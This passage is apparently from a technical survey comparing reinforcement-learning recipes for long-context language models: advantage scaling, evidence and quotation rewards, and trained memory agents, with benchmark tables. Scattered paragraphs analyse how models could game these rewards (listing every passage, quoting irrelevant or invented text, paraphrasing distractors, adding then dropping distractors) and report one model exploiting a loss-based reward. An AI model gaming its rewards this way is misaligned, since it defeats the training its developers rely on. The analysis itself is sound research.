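*QwenLong-L1.5* divides by the standard deviation of all rewards for the same task in the current batch:

A = (r − mean of the group) / std(all rewards for the task in the batch)

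If the task-wide standard deviation is 0.25, the four rollouts get advantages of ±0.02 / 0.25 = ±0.08. The small difference still affects the update, but much less than a large one on the same task.

The recipe also controls which tasks appear in each batch. With random sampling, a task that makes up 5% of the data would supply an average of about six of the 128 questions in a batch, but often as few as three or as many as nine. The Tongyi Lab team found that entropy rose quickly under random sampling, so they draw equal numbers of questions from five types of task: multiple choice, multi-hop questions, general reading comprehension, memory of dialogues, and calculations across many documents. Before training, they also balance the questions by difficulty, using the starting model's success rate.

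They tested these changes on the 4B model:

| Training | Average of six benchmarks | MRCR | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 56.07 | 40.90 | 59.1 |
| Balanced batches | 56.86 | 51.66 | 57.9 |
| Balanced batches, batch-wide deviation | 57.45 | 48.43 | 59.3 |
| Balanced batches, task-wide deviation | 58.62 | 53.23 | 59.7 |

Balanced batches and the task-wide deviation together raised the average score by 2.55 points, 2.1 of which came from MRCR. Balanced batches alone raised the MRCR score by almost 11 points and lowered the average of the other five benchmarks. The team collected few dialogues, so giving each task an equal share of the batch may have helped MRCR just by increasing training on similar tasks. If so, part of the gain comes from the changed mix of training data and not from steadier training.

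Balanced batches kept entropy more stable, but responses still became much longer during training. Adding the task-wide deviation largely prevented this. The team suggests that it helped because separate scales make the advantages more accurate, and because the task-wide deviation is usually larger than a group's own, which makes the updates smaller. A run with plain GRPO and a lower learning rate would help show whether smaller updates are enough.

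Xu and colleagues provide some independent support. Their recipe fixes each dataset's share of a batch and scales advantages by task. When they removed both features, the 4B model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 57.58 to 56.05, with drops on all seven. MRCR isn't one of the seven, so balancing seems to help beyond that test, though probably by only a point or two.

### TMN-Reweight

Lv and colleagues argue that *QwenLong-L1.5* measures the wrong kind of variation. Its task-wide deviation depends both on how much rollouts differ on the same question and on how much questions differ in difficulty. GRPO compares rollouts only within a question, so Lv and colleagues want to exclude differences in difficulty. Their method, TMN-Reweight, first calculates the standard deviation σ for each question, then combines these values for all questions of the same task in the batch:

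σ_task = √(mean of σ² over the task's questions)

A = (r − mean of the group) / σ_task

Suppose a batch contains two questions from the passage task, with these rewards:

- Question 1: 0.80, 0.80, 0.84, 0.84
- Question 2: 0.30, 0.30, 0.34, 0.34

The standard deviation of all eight rewards is 0.25, almost entirely because the second question is harder. *QwenLong-L1.5* would therefore use advantages of ±0.08 for both questions. Within each question, the standard deviation is 0.02, so σ_task is 0.02 and TMN-Reweight starts with advantages of ±1. If the second question's rewards were 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.80, σ_task would be 0.25 and the first question's advantages would shrink to ±0.08. With TMN-Reweight, a small difference in rewards therefore produces small advantages only if rollouts differ more on other questions of the same task.

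To support this choice, Lv and colleagues show that, without any division, the squared size of a question's update is at most the average, over responses, of (r − mean)² times the squared gradient of the response's log probability. If the gradients are similar in size, the variance of rewards within a question determines how large the update can be. Dividing by σ_task then puts all tasks on roughly the same scale. The assumption of similar gradients is only approximate, since responses to different tasks can differ greatly in length.

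The method made the advantages more even across the nine tasks. Lv and colleagues calculated the average size of the advantages for each task, then the spread of these averages relative to their mean. The spread was 0.54 without any division, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with the new scaling. This confirms that the formula works as intended, but it doesn't show that a model learns more from it.

The second step is the difficulty adjustment described earlier, which multiplies positive advantages by w = exp(0.5 − p) and divides negative ones by it, where p is roughly the share of successful rollouts. With partial credit, it isn't obvious what counts as a success. Lv and colleagues use a threshold that combines the question's own mean with the mean for its task:

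threshold = 0.8 × question mean + 0.2 × task mean

In the original example, the task mean is 0.57. The first question's threshold is 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.77. All four rollouts exceed it, so p is 1, w is 0.61 and the advantages change from +1 and −1 to +0.61 and −1.65. The second question's threshold is 0.37, which no rollout reaches, so its advantages become +1.65 and −0.61. The better attempts at the second, harder question now count more than those at the first.

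The first step changes little for the rarest tasks. Lv and colleagues sample questions at random, and summarization makes up only 0.5% of their data, so a batch of 128 questions will usually contain one summarization question or none. When there is only one, σ_task equals that question's own standard deviation, and the scaling is identical to GRPO's. Ranking is equally rare, even though the method was introduced partly because tasks like these have different scoring rules.

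TMN-Reweight raised the 4B model's average over six benchmarks from 62.2 with plain GRPO to 63.0. Nearly all of this comes from CorpusQA, which rose by 4.5 points, while MRCR fell by 2.0. The result also depends on the 0.8 in the threshold formula:

| Weight of the question's own mean | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 |
| 0.8 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 61.5 |

With settings of 0 and 1, the method did worse than plain GRPO. Lv and colleagues chose the best of the four settings on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain, which makes the 0.8-point improvement look more reliable than it is. They didn't test the scaling and the difficulty weights separately, or compare their scaling with that of *QwenLong-L1.5*. They claim gains at both model sizes but report results for TMN-Reweight only on the 4B model.

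Training on the same data with plain GRPO had already raised the 4B model's score by 9.2 points, more than eleven times as much as TMN-Reweight added.

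## Rewarding the model for finding evidence

All the rewards described so far depend only on the final answer. In the filings example, a rollout that misses only the footnote earns 0, the same as a rollout that finds nothing. An evidence reward adds a score for finding, citing or using the right passages. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) give a mathematical argument that long-context training needs one.

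### Why an answer reward may not teach retrieval

Chen and colleagues divide the input into passages and treat each response as two decisions: which passages to select, and what to answer given that selection. Their argument has four steps:

1. The expected answer reward depends on which of the necessary passages the model has selected.
2. Training strengthens the model's tendency to select a passage in proportion to a gradient, which measures how fast the expected reward rises with that tendency. If the model selects the passage with probability p, the gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward with the passage and the average reward without it.
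3. If the answer needs several passages together, selecting one of them makes a difference only when the model has also selected the others.
4. Early in training, the model rarely selects all the others. The gradient for each passage is then close to zero, and the model hardly learns to select it.

Suppose the model selects each of the three passages in the filings independently with probability 0.1, and answers correctly only if it has all three. It selects both passages other than the footnote with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the gradient for the footnote from the answer reward is 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009. With an added evidence reward of 1/3 for each necessary passage, the model earns 1/3 for selecting the footnote whether or not it finds the other two. This adds 0.09 × 1/3 = 0.03 to the gradient, about 33 times as much as the answer reward provides.

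In this example only one rollout in a thousand contains all three passages. More than 99% of groups of eight therefore contain no successful rollout and produce no update. With the evidence reward, about 92% of groups contain rollouts with different scores.

The benefit depends on how well the model already retrieves:

| Probability of selecting each passage | Gradient from the answer reward | Gradient from the evidence reward |
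|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.7 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.030 |

Above a probability of about 0.58, the answer reward gives the stronger signal, because the other two passages are usually present. The argument therefore applies mainly to models that retrieve poorly and to questions that need many passages.

The proof also has a gap. Chen and colleagues present their upper limit on the gradient as valid even when the model's selections depend on one another, but one step holds only if selecting a passage doesn't make the others more likely. For a model that selects all three passages with probability 0.1 and otherwise selects none, their formula limits the gradient for the footnote to 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009. The true value is 0.09, because this model always answers correctly when it selects the footnote. Real models probably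 lie somewhere in between, since a footnote about a sold division may lead a model to the revenue figure it corrects.

### Scoring a list of passages

LongRLVR labels each passage with an identifier. Before answering, the model lists the identifiers of the passages it needs. The score for the list depends on precision P, the share of listed passages that are necessary, and recall R, the share of necessary passages that are on the list:

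F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Chen and colleagues set β to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. If a model lists four passages, including two of the three necessary ones, its precision (P) is 0.5, its recall (R) is 0.667 and its F-score (F) is 0.625.

A model could easily game recall alone by listing every passage. Each training document has 64 passages, so if three are necessary, listing all 64 gives perfect recall but an F of only 0.20.

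The evidence reward also depends on the answer:

evidence reward = ηF + (1 − η) × answer reward × F

With η at 0.1, the list that scored 0.625 earns a reward of 0.0625 if the answer is wrong and 0.625 if it is right. Adding the answer reward brings the totals to 0.0625 and 1.625. This is meant to keep the model from improving its lists at the expense of its answers.

The small η limits the influence of the lists only when some of the eight answers are right. When all eight are wrong, the rewards differ only because of the lists, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a good list as large an advantage as a right answer would get. This is how the model learns from questions it can't yet solve. The reward doesn't check whether the model used the passages it listed, so a model could list the right ones and answer from memory.

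The method requires questions with labeled evidence. Chen and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model generate 46,000 such questions about books, scientific papers and code, with inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. One question, about J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, asks why a people called the Mehrikans died out despite defeating a European fleet. Four passages labeled as evidence cover the cause of the war, its outcome, and the climate changes and diseases that followed. For each question, the researchers gave the Qwen3 model only a cluster of related passages, so if the model in training lists a useful passage from elsewhere in the document, the reward counts it as a mistake.

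### How much the evidence reward added

Chen and colleagues trained three models that didn't reason at length beforehand. They compared LongRLVR with plain GRPO on the same data.

| Model | Training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.77 | 30.4 | 49.31 |
| | Answer reward only | 67.80 | 32.4 | 49.62 |
| | LongRLVR | 80.33 | 36.2 | 53.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | None | 65.00 | 33.0 | 66.45 |
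| | Answer reward only | 66.90 | 32.4 | 69.27 |
| | LongRLVR | 78.67 | 38.6 | 79.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | None | 75.20 | 40.2 | 73.55 |
| | Answer reward only | 73.17 | 39.8 | 72.33 |
| | LongRLVR | 88.90 | 46.5 | 78.42 |

LongRLVR did better than the answer reward alone in all nine comparisons. On RULER-QA, the question-answering part of RULER, the 14B model scored 75.20 before training, 73.17 after training with the answer reward alone, and 88.90 after training with LongRLVR. LongRLVR therefore improved the model by 13.7 points, though Chen and colleagues emphasize its 15.7-point lead over the answer reward.

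The answer-only runs are surprisingly weak, given that LoongRL improved Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes by more than 20 points with answer rewards alone, though on other benchmarks. The training questions may be part of the reason. The published example has a whole sentence as its reference answer, which is harder to check than a name or a date. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the 14B model's scores on all three benchmarks.

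Gao and Marttinen (2026) later found a much smaller effect in *MAVEN*, where they trained three models with a similar list score as a baseline for their own method. The list score added 1.0 to 1.3 points on LongBench v2 over the answer reward alone, whereas LongRLVR added 3.8 to 6.7. Their baseline weighted precision and recall equally and didn't tie the list score to the answer. They also used a fifth as many questions, a third of them from the LongRLVR data.

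Chen and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately on the 7B model. With only the answer reward, recall soon stopped rising and the training reward leveled off. With only the list score, recall kept rising and the LongBench v2 score improved quickly at first, which suggests that practicing retrieval helps by itself. But the LongBench v2 score later fell. Once the model lists passages well, further updates keep adjusting it to improve the lists, and the reward does not penalize changes that make its answers worse.

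The best value of η was 0.1. At 0, the model earns nothing for a good list unless its answer is also right, so the reward signal is sparse again. At 1, the model earns the same reward for a list whether or not its answer is right, which also lowered the score. Chen and colleagues chose η and β on LongBench v2 itself, so the gains on that benchmark may be slightly too high.

The choice of training questions also mattered. Training on the lowest-rated generated questions instead of the highest-rated lowered the 7B model's LongBench v2 score from 38.6 to 34.8, and removing the hardest questions lowered it from 38.6 to 35.8. The evidence reward accounted for 6.2 points on the same test.

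### Rewarding any accurate quote

Labels are expensive, and listing identifiers only works if someone has divided the input into passages. A simpler approach is to have the model quote the input while it reasons. In CARE, a method by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, the model puts its quotes between special markers. It first learns this format from 7,739 example responses with labeled facts woven into the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then needs only questions and answers:

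reward = 0.7 × F1 score of the answer + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × quotation

The quotation score is 1 if the response contains marked quotes and all of them occur in the input.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.39 on five benchmarks without the quotation score and 56.24 with it. Mixing in harder questions with longer inputs raised the average to 58.36. The results on CofCA are the most relevant to the purpose of the reward, because CofCA alters Wikipedia passages to contradict what a model may remember. The model scored 58.38 on CofCA before training, 57.26 after training without the quotation score, and 60.60 after training with it.

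The reward is easy to game, since quoting a document's title earns as much as quoting the decisive footnote. It also has no effect once every rollout quotes accurately.

### Indiscriminate copying

Encouraging a model to quote can do harm if it already copies too much. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on school-style math problems scattered through long numerical descriptions. It measured overlap, the share of short word sequences in a model's reasoning that also occur in the input. With 8,000-token inputs and three-token sequences, overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. Overlap rose in every model as inputs grew, reaching 70.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus at 64,000 tokens.

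Sequences of ten tokens are a better sign of deliberate copying because they seldom match by chance. When fewer than 40% of these matched the input, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55–64% of problems correctly and reasoned for about 21,000 tokens. At higher overlap, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and the reasoning grew to over 58,000 tokens. In an extreme case from another test, a Qwen3.5 model was asked for the three most frequent words in a text. It copied the text until it ran out of tokens and never answered.

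These are correlations, and a model may copy more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. The pattern held when Fang and colleagues compared problems with the same number of reasoning steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. They also found that DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the relevant text and less of the rest when it answered correctly. Five of the other six models also copied more selectively in correct answers.

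Their reward, GEAR, therefore treats the two kinds of text differently:

reward = answer reward + 0.1 × overlap with evidence − 0.3 × overlap with distractors

Suppose 20% of the three-token sequences in a response match the evidence and 10% match only distractors. The response gains 0.02 and loses 0.03. A more selective response, with 30% matching the evidence and 5% matching only distractors, gains 0.03 and loses 0.015.

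Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems with inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Answer reward and evidence overlap | Full GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| 35B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| 27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

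Rewarding overlap with the evidence without penalizing distractors made all three models perform worse than using the answer reward alone. On RULER, it lengthened the 35B model's reasoning from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, while full GEAR shortened it to 2,066. One reason may be that distractors share many phrases with the evidence, so copying a distractor such as "the number of parrots in the zoo equals" can earn the bonus.

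The penalty alone didn't work either. In tests at 32,000 tokens, the 9B model averaged 72.0 with it, compared with 78.5 with the answer reward and 81.3 with full GEAR. The balance between bonus and penalty also matters, since the model did no better than with the answer reward alone when both weights were 0.1 or both were 0.3.

A model could evade the penalty by paraphrasing distractors, because the reward counts only exact matches. It could also raise its bonus by repeating the evidence. The bonus can't exceed 0.1, but when every answer in a group is right, even a small difference in overlap determines which responses the update favors.

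### Judging quotes without labels

GEAR needs to know where the evidence is. *LongR* estimates the value of a quote without labels. The model puts its quotes in square brackets, and a separate model with fixed weights, the verifier, calculates how predictable each one is. If L(s) is the verifier's average loss per token on quote s by itself, and L(s | question, document) its loss when it also sees the question and document, the quote earns

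1 − L(s | question, document) / L(s)

A high loss means that the text is hard to predict. Suppose the footnote about the sold division has a loss of 4.0 by itself and 0.4 with the question and filings. It scores 1 − 0.4/4.0 = 0.9. A stock phrase such as "revenue may vary from year to year" might go from 1.0 to 0.6 and score only 0.4, because it was already fairly predictable. The evidence reward is the average score over all distinct quotes. It is added to the 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format.

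*LongR* also tested the plain difference in loss as a reward, which would be 3.6 for the footnote and 0.4 for the stock phrase. This rewards obscure text heavily, and the model exploited it with long-winded and esoteric quotes. The 8B model scored 32.4 on LongBench v2 with this reward, compared with 32.8 with answer rewards alone and 36.2 with the ratio. A control run with the same instruction to quote but no reward for quoting scored 31.8, so the instruction doesn't explain the gain.

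The ratio can still reward irrelevant text, because anything copied from a document becomes easier to predict once the verifier sees the document. In one published example, an irrelevant quote scored 0.38 and the relevant one 0.91. The relevant quote scored higher in every test that used rare names, numbers and other specific facts as decoys. In another test, switching the question from one fact to another always reversed which quote scored higher. Averaging removes the incentive to pile up quotes, but a response with one irrelevant quote still earns more than a response with none. On needle tests, the model trained with this reward wrote responses about as long as those of a model trained only on answers, and cited about as many distractors.

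Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, train a language model to judge the evidence instead. Under their method, EAPO, each response has four parts: an analysis of the question, verbatim quotes, reasoning from the quotes, and an answer. The judge sees the quotes from all six rollouts together and scores each set from 1 to 5. After rescaling the scores within the group to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

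0.1 × format + 0.3 × evidence score + 0.6 × answer reward

Every 20 updates, the judge trains on rollouts where its score was high and the answer was correct, or its score was low and the answer was wrong. Over 60 updates, its accuracy at picking the best of six sets of quotes rose from 69% to 74%. With a fixed judge, the model stopped improving after about 50 updates.

EAPO raised the average score of a 30B Qwen3 reasoning model on eight benchmarks from 58.0 to 63.1, while the answer reward alone raised it to 59.2. Increasing the weight of the evidence score from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered EAPO's average to 59.2.

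The judge receives the question and the quotes but not the document, so it can't check whether a quote is genuine. A model could therefore invent a sentence that supports its answer. Training the judge on outcomes discourages invented quotes that lead to wrong answers, but it would reinforce those that accompany right ones. Human annotators found the quotes sufficient to support the answer in 97.3% of EAPO's responses and 92.6% of the answer-only model's. They judged only whether the quotes supported the answer, so some quotes could still be invented.

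Guan and colleagues call finding evidence the decisive bottleneck. In their main supporting experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the evidence for multi-hop questions and a 30B model without special training answered from it. The model scored 63.0%, compared with 45.0% on the same benchmark in their main results. But Gemini had seen the correct answers, so its selections may have pointed to them unusually clearly. The extracts were also much shorter than the original documents, which may have helped, since Du and colleagues found that length harms reasoning even when retrieval succeeds. The model still got 37% of the questions wrong when given the evidence, so reasoning remains a substantial part of the problem.

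### Rewarding changes to an evidence list

A passage can become useful only after the model has found another, and a promising one can turn out to be misleading. Gao and Marttinen therefore let the model edit a list of evidence as it reasons. It can add a passage, link two passages by explaining how they fit together, drop a passage, or answer. Their method, MAVEN, scores each edit by how it affects a verifier's ability to predict the correct answer. If ℓ(E) is the verifier's average loss per token on the correct answer, given the question and evidence list E, the value of the list is

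V(E) = (ℓ(empty list) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(empty list)

Suppose the 2023 revenue figure and the footnote each have a value of 0.05 alone, but a combined value of 0.60. The model adds the revenue figure first, which raises the value by only 0.05. To compensate, MAVEN adds hindsight credit, the amount by which the final value would fall without the passage, here 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The reward for adding a passage is 0.6 times the immediate gain plus 0.4 times the hindsight credit, so the revenue figure earns 0.03 + 0.22 = 0.25. The footnote's immediate gain is 0.55, but MAVEN caps this at 0.3, so the footnote earns 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40.

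The reward for linking the two is 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50, the value they have only in combination. The reward for dropping a passage is the resulting change in value, so it is usually positive for a distractor and negative for useful evidence.

MAVEN calculates a separate advantage for each type of action and applies it only to the tokens of that action. If a rollout adds a distractor and later drops it, training can discourage adding it and encourage dropping it. Under ordinary GRPO, both actions would receive the same advantage, calculated for the whole response.

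The models first learned the format from 2,000 example responses and then trained on 9,000 questions. On LongBench v2, MAVEN scored 36.6 with Llama-3.1-8B, 43.5 with Qwen2.5-14B and 48.8 with a 30B Qwen3 model. The strongest baseline, which scored the final list and encouraged exploration in the prompt, reached 33.1, 40.3 and 44.8. Without the reward for dropping passages, more distractors stayed on the list.

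The obvious way to game MAVEN is to add distractors and then drop them. If a distractor lowers the value by 0.2, adding it is penalized by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and dropping it is rewarded with 0.2. The final objective gives adding a higher weight than dropping (0.5 versus 0.2), but each action type is scaled separately, so the weights don't guarantee a net penalty. Gao and Marttinen therefore limit each response to seven additions, three removals and four links. Some of their example responses add a distractor and then drop it, because they needed to show the model how to drop a passage.

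### Better rewards or better data?

Xu and colleagues object to the premise of all these methods. They gained between 3.2 and 7.2 points with answer rewards alone by training on a broad mixture of tasks, and argue that varied data makes elaborate rewards unnecessary. The experiments with evidence rewards also show how much the answer reward contributed in each case:

| Method | Model | Training data | Change with answer reward | Added by evidence reward |
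|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRLVR | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 46,000 generated questions | −0.4 | +6.7 |
| MAVEN | Qwen2.5-14B | 9,000 questions, mostly multi-hop | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| CARE | Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension questions | +6.1 | +1.9 |
| LongR | Qwen3-8B after SFT | About 3,600 document questions | +6.2 | +3.4 |
| EAPO | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 4,664 questions about text and tables | +1.2 | +3.9 |
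| GEAR | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 3,200 problems from three sources | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Broad mixture | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 14,069 examples from eight datasets | +6.4 | not tested |

The benchmarks differ, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared between rows, and CARE's answer-reward figure includes its SFT. Still, the evidence that answer rewards hardly work on long inputs comes mostly from LongRLVR. GEAR's answer reward produced more than twice the gain that its evidence terms added. But evidence rewards helped in all six studies that tested them, including two with models that could already reason at length, so their benefit isn't limited to weak starting models.

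The two sides also selected their questions differently. Xu and colleagues left out questions that their strongest model always failed, because an answer reward gives little or no signal on them. Chen and colleagues removed only easy questions and kept the hard ones, where an evidence reward can help most. Each side's data therefore suited its own reward. If the gradient argument is right, a strong model trained on moderately difficult questions should learn well from answers alone, as Xu and colleagues found.

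No experiment has properly tested varied data and evidence rewards together. Xu and colleagues came close when they added a second reward to their varied mixture, with DeepSeek-V3.2 judging whether the model's reasoning was coherent and combined the retrieved information correctly. The 4B model's average fell from 57.6 to 56.3. But their data had no evidence labels, so the judge couldn't check whether the model had found the right passages. They suggest that this made the judge's scores noisy, and that an extra reward may help less when the data is already varied. GEAR used evidence rewards with somewhat varied data, which included math problems, questions about fictional encyclopedias and questions about web documents, but Fang and colleagues didn't compare this mixture with a narrower or broader one.

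A direct test would train the same model four times, on narrow and broad data, each with and without an evidence reward. This could be done without existing evidence labels. Several of the datasets in Xu and colleagues' mixture come from programs that place the evidence in the text, so the programs could also record its location, and LongR's reward doesn't need labels.

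## Reading in chunks with a trained memory

The methods described so far, including evidence rewards, train a model that has the whole input in its context window. A memory agent can handle inputs longer than the window because it reads them in chunks and keeps notes:

1. The model receives the question, its current notes (empty at first) and the next chunk of text.
2. It writes new notes, which replace the old ones. In some versions it also plans what to look for next.
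3. The system discards the chunk and repeats the process until the text ends.
4. The model answers from the question and the final notes alone.

The notes have a maximum length, so each step takes about the same amount of computation, and the total computation grows in proportion to the input. With chunks of 5,000 tokens and a window of 8,000, the model reads an input of a million tokens in 200 steps. Together these steps need about an eightieth of the attention computation of reading a million tokens at once, although the model also has to write its notes 200 times.

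### How notes lose facts

Suppose the company filings from the earlier example arrive in three chunks with slightly different contents. The question is again how fast revenue from the continuing business grew between 2023 and 2024.

| Chunk | Relevant content | Notes afterwards | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 revenue of twelve divisions, including $40 million for Norvik | No total revenue yet | Find total revenue for 2023 |
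| 2 | Total 2023 revenue of $840 million | 2023 total: $840 million | Find 2024 revenue and any divisions sold |
| 3 | Sale of Norvik; 2024 revenue of $920 million from the continuing business | 2023 total: $840 million; 2024: $920 million; Norvik sold | Answer |

The answer now depends on Norvik's $40 million, but the model didn't write that figure down because nothing in chunk 1 set Norvik apart from the other eleven divisions. The model will probably answer 9.5%, when the correct answer is 15%. A model with all three chunks in its window could look back at the figure. Noting all twelve figures would have helped here, but over hundreds of chunks the notes would fill up with facts kept only because they might matter later.

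*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reinforcement learning recipe on which later memory agents build, and it describes a real failure of this kind. The model had to name the younger brother of a guest star in the television episode "The Hard Easy". At step 143, it read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother and dismissed this as not directly relevant. At step 215, it learned that Doyle-Murray was a guest star, but Bill Murray was no longer in its notes. The notes still included a racing driver's younger brother, presumably because he matched the wording of the question.

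A model can also lose a fact that it recognized as useful. In another example, the model had to find where a singer's former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, has its headquarters. By the time the model read that the answer was Mumbai, its notes were full of the headquarters of pizza chains and other unrelated companies. It added Tata at the end, but the length limit cut off the entry before the location. Later it assigned Tata the headquarters of a different company.

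Even a small risk of loss at each rewrite adds up. A fact with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite has a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (Li, Yeh and Li, 2026) measured such losses in a memory agent without reinforcement learning. As inputs grew, the correct answer still appeared in the agent's notes at some point for a stable share of questions. But at 896,000 tokens, fewer than 30% of those answers were still in the notes at the end.

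Li and colleagues conclude that keeping facts is the main bottleneck. But their measure would also count the Bill Murray case as a loss, because the model named him in its notes while explaining why he was irrelevant. The figure therefore combines overwriting with failures to recognize relevant facts.

Their remedy requires no training. They divide the notes into four sections and let the model rewrite only the section it has left unchanged the longest, so each section is rewritten a quarter as often. Accuracy at 896,000 tokens rose from 21.6% to 49.7%.

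### MemAgent and its shared reward

Yu and colleagues instead train the model to take better notes. Their agent, MemAgent, has a window of about 8,000 tokens, including 5,000 for a chunk of the input and 1,024 for notes. For each training question, the model produces 16 rollouts, each with all its note-writing steps and a final answer. A rule-based program checks the answer, and every step in the rollout receives the same advantage, calculated as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

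Suppose a rollout's notes leave out Norvik's revenue from chunk 1 but are perfect for chunks 2 and 3. Training then discourages the good notes as much as the omission.

Correct rollouts have a similar problem. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *InfoMem* that focused and cluttered notes earn the same reward if both lead to the right answer.

When more steps share a reward, it is harder to detect the effect of any one step. Yu and colleagues limit this problem by training on inputs of about 28,000 tokens and then up to 60,000, or about 6 to 12 chunks. They rely on the skill carrying over to hundreds of chunks.

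It does on multi-hop questions like those in training. The table compares MemAgent with other ways of using models of the same size. The scores without training come from Li and colleagues, who allowed longer notes.

| Method, with 14B Qwen2.5 models | 7K tokens | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input, model with a million-token window | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | |
| Memory agent without training | 62.2 | 42.2 | 21.6 | |
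| Eight articles retrieved by similarity to the question | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| MemAgent | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

Training made a large difference, but simple retrieval did almost as well up to 896,000 tokens. Each length has 128 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The retrieval model was not trained with reinforcement learning, which might have improved its answers too.

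MemAgent has a reported average of 51.0 on LongBench v1, 3.7 points above the 47.3 average of the five retrieval scores. The reported retrieval average is only 39.4, apparently because the sum of the five scores was divided by six, which inflates the lead to 11.6 points. With 7B models, the corrected lead is 11.5 points, so trained notes may help weaker models more.

### What memory training costs

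*QwenLong-L1.5* adds the written plan to MemAgent's method but keeps the shared reward. It also withholds instructions about the answer's format until the end, so they don't interfere with note-taking.

The Tongyi Lab team found that mixing memory training with training on whole inputs made training slower and less stable. They therefore trained a separate model for memory, starting from the model that had finished the three stages on whole inputs, and then merged the two. In its simplest form, merging averages each pair of corresponding weights, so 0.30 and 0.34 become 0.32. The team used a more selective method called SCE, then trained the merged model on whole inputs in a fourth stage.

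| Model | Whole input, average of six benchmarks | Memory agent, MRCR at 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.92 | 4.24 |
| After stage 1 | 69.59 | 17.14 |
| After stage 2 | 70.46 | 17.05 |
| After stage 3 | 71.59 | 12.66 |
| After memory training | 68.53 | 20.34 |
| After merging | 71.18 | 21.68 |
| After stage 4 | 71.82 | 22.53 |

Memory training lowered the average score on whole inputs from 71.59 to 68.53, and merging raised it back to 71.18. More than half of the loss came from LongBench v2, which fell from 57.65 to 47.91. Merging raised LongBench v2 only to 52.88, but CorpusQA finished higher than before memory training, which helped the average recover more fully.

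Most of the model's improvement as a memory agent came before any memory training. Stage 1, which trained on whole inputs of at most 20,000 tokens, accounts for 12.9 of the 18.3 points gained on MRCR. Memory training added 7.7 points, but some of these recovered a loss in stage 3. Learning to find and use evidence within one window apparently also helps a model take notes on each chunk.

### Results beyond 128,000 tokens

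The Tongyi Lab team compared the finished model with other memory agents and with models that read the whole input.

| Model | MRCR, 128K–512K | MRCR, 512K–1M | CorpusQA, 1M | CorpusQA, 4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole input* | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 53.83 | 39.51 | 53.11 | |
| Qwen-Flash-Thinking-1M | 22.10 | 9.97 | 2.75 | |
| *Memory agent* | | | | |
| MemAgent-14B | 6.78 | 3.11 | 9.70 | 9.09 |
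| Qwen3-30B, before training | 16.55 | 4.24 | 15.32 | 9.52 |
| QwenLong-L1.5 | 34.87 | 22.53 | 20.72 | 14.29 |

These gains are large in relative terms, but the scores are still low. On MRCR at 512,000 to a million tokens, training raised the score more than fivefold, but Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored 17 points higher by reading the whole input. On CorpusQA at 4 million tokens, the score rose by half, or one more correct answer for every 21 questions, and the trained model still fails about six questions in seven.

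MemAgent's scores are surprisingly low, given that it answered 71% of multi-hop questions correctly at 3.5 million tokens. It builds on an older model, but these tasks also require it to fit more information into its notes, which have room for only about a thousand tokens. A typical multi-hop question needs two or three facts, which fit in a few lines. For MRCR, the notes have to preserve a whole passage word for word, and for CorpusQA they may have to hold figures from dozens of documents.

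Models with large context windows have also improved since Gemini-2.5-Pro, and GPT-6 Astra is nearly perfect on MRCR at up to a million tokens. Memory agents now make the most sense for inputs longer than these windows and for small models that have to run on limited hardware.

### Rewarding individual notes

Several later projects try to solve the credit problem by scoring the notes themselves. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMemR1, an agent that gets a reward at each step for any increase in the share of the correct answer's words that appear in its notes. The agent can also search its old notes. Its 7B version averaged 54.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA with 50 to 6,400 documents, compared with 50.6% for MemAgent.

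Neither feature would help much with Norvik. The correct answer, 15%, doesn't appear in the filings, so noting the $40 million would earn no step reward. Searching old notes can't recover the $40 million either, because the model never wrote it down.

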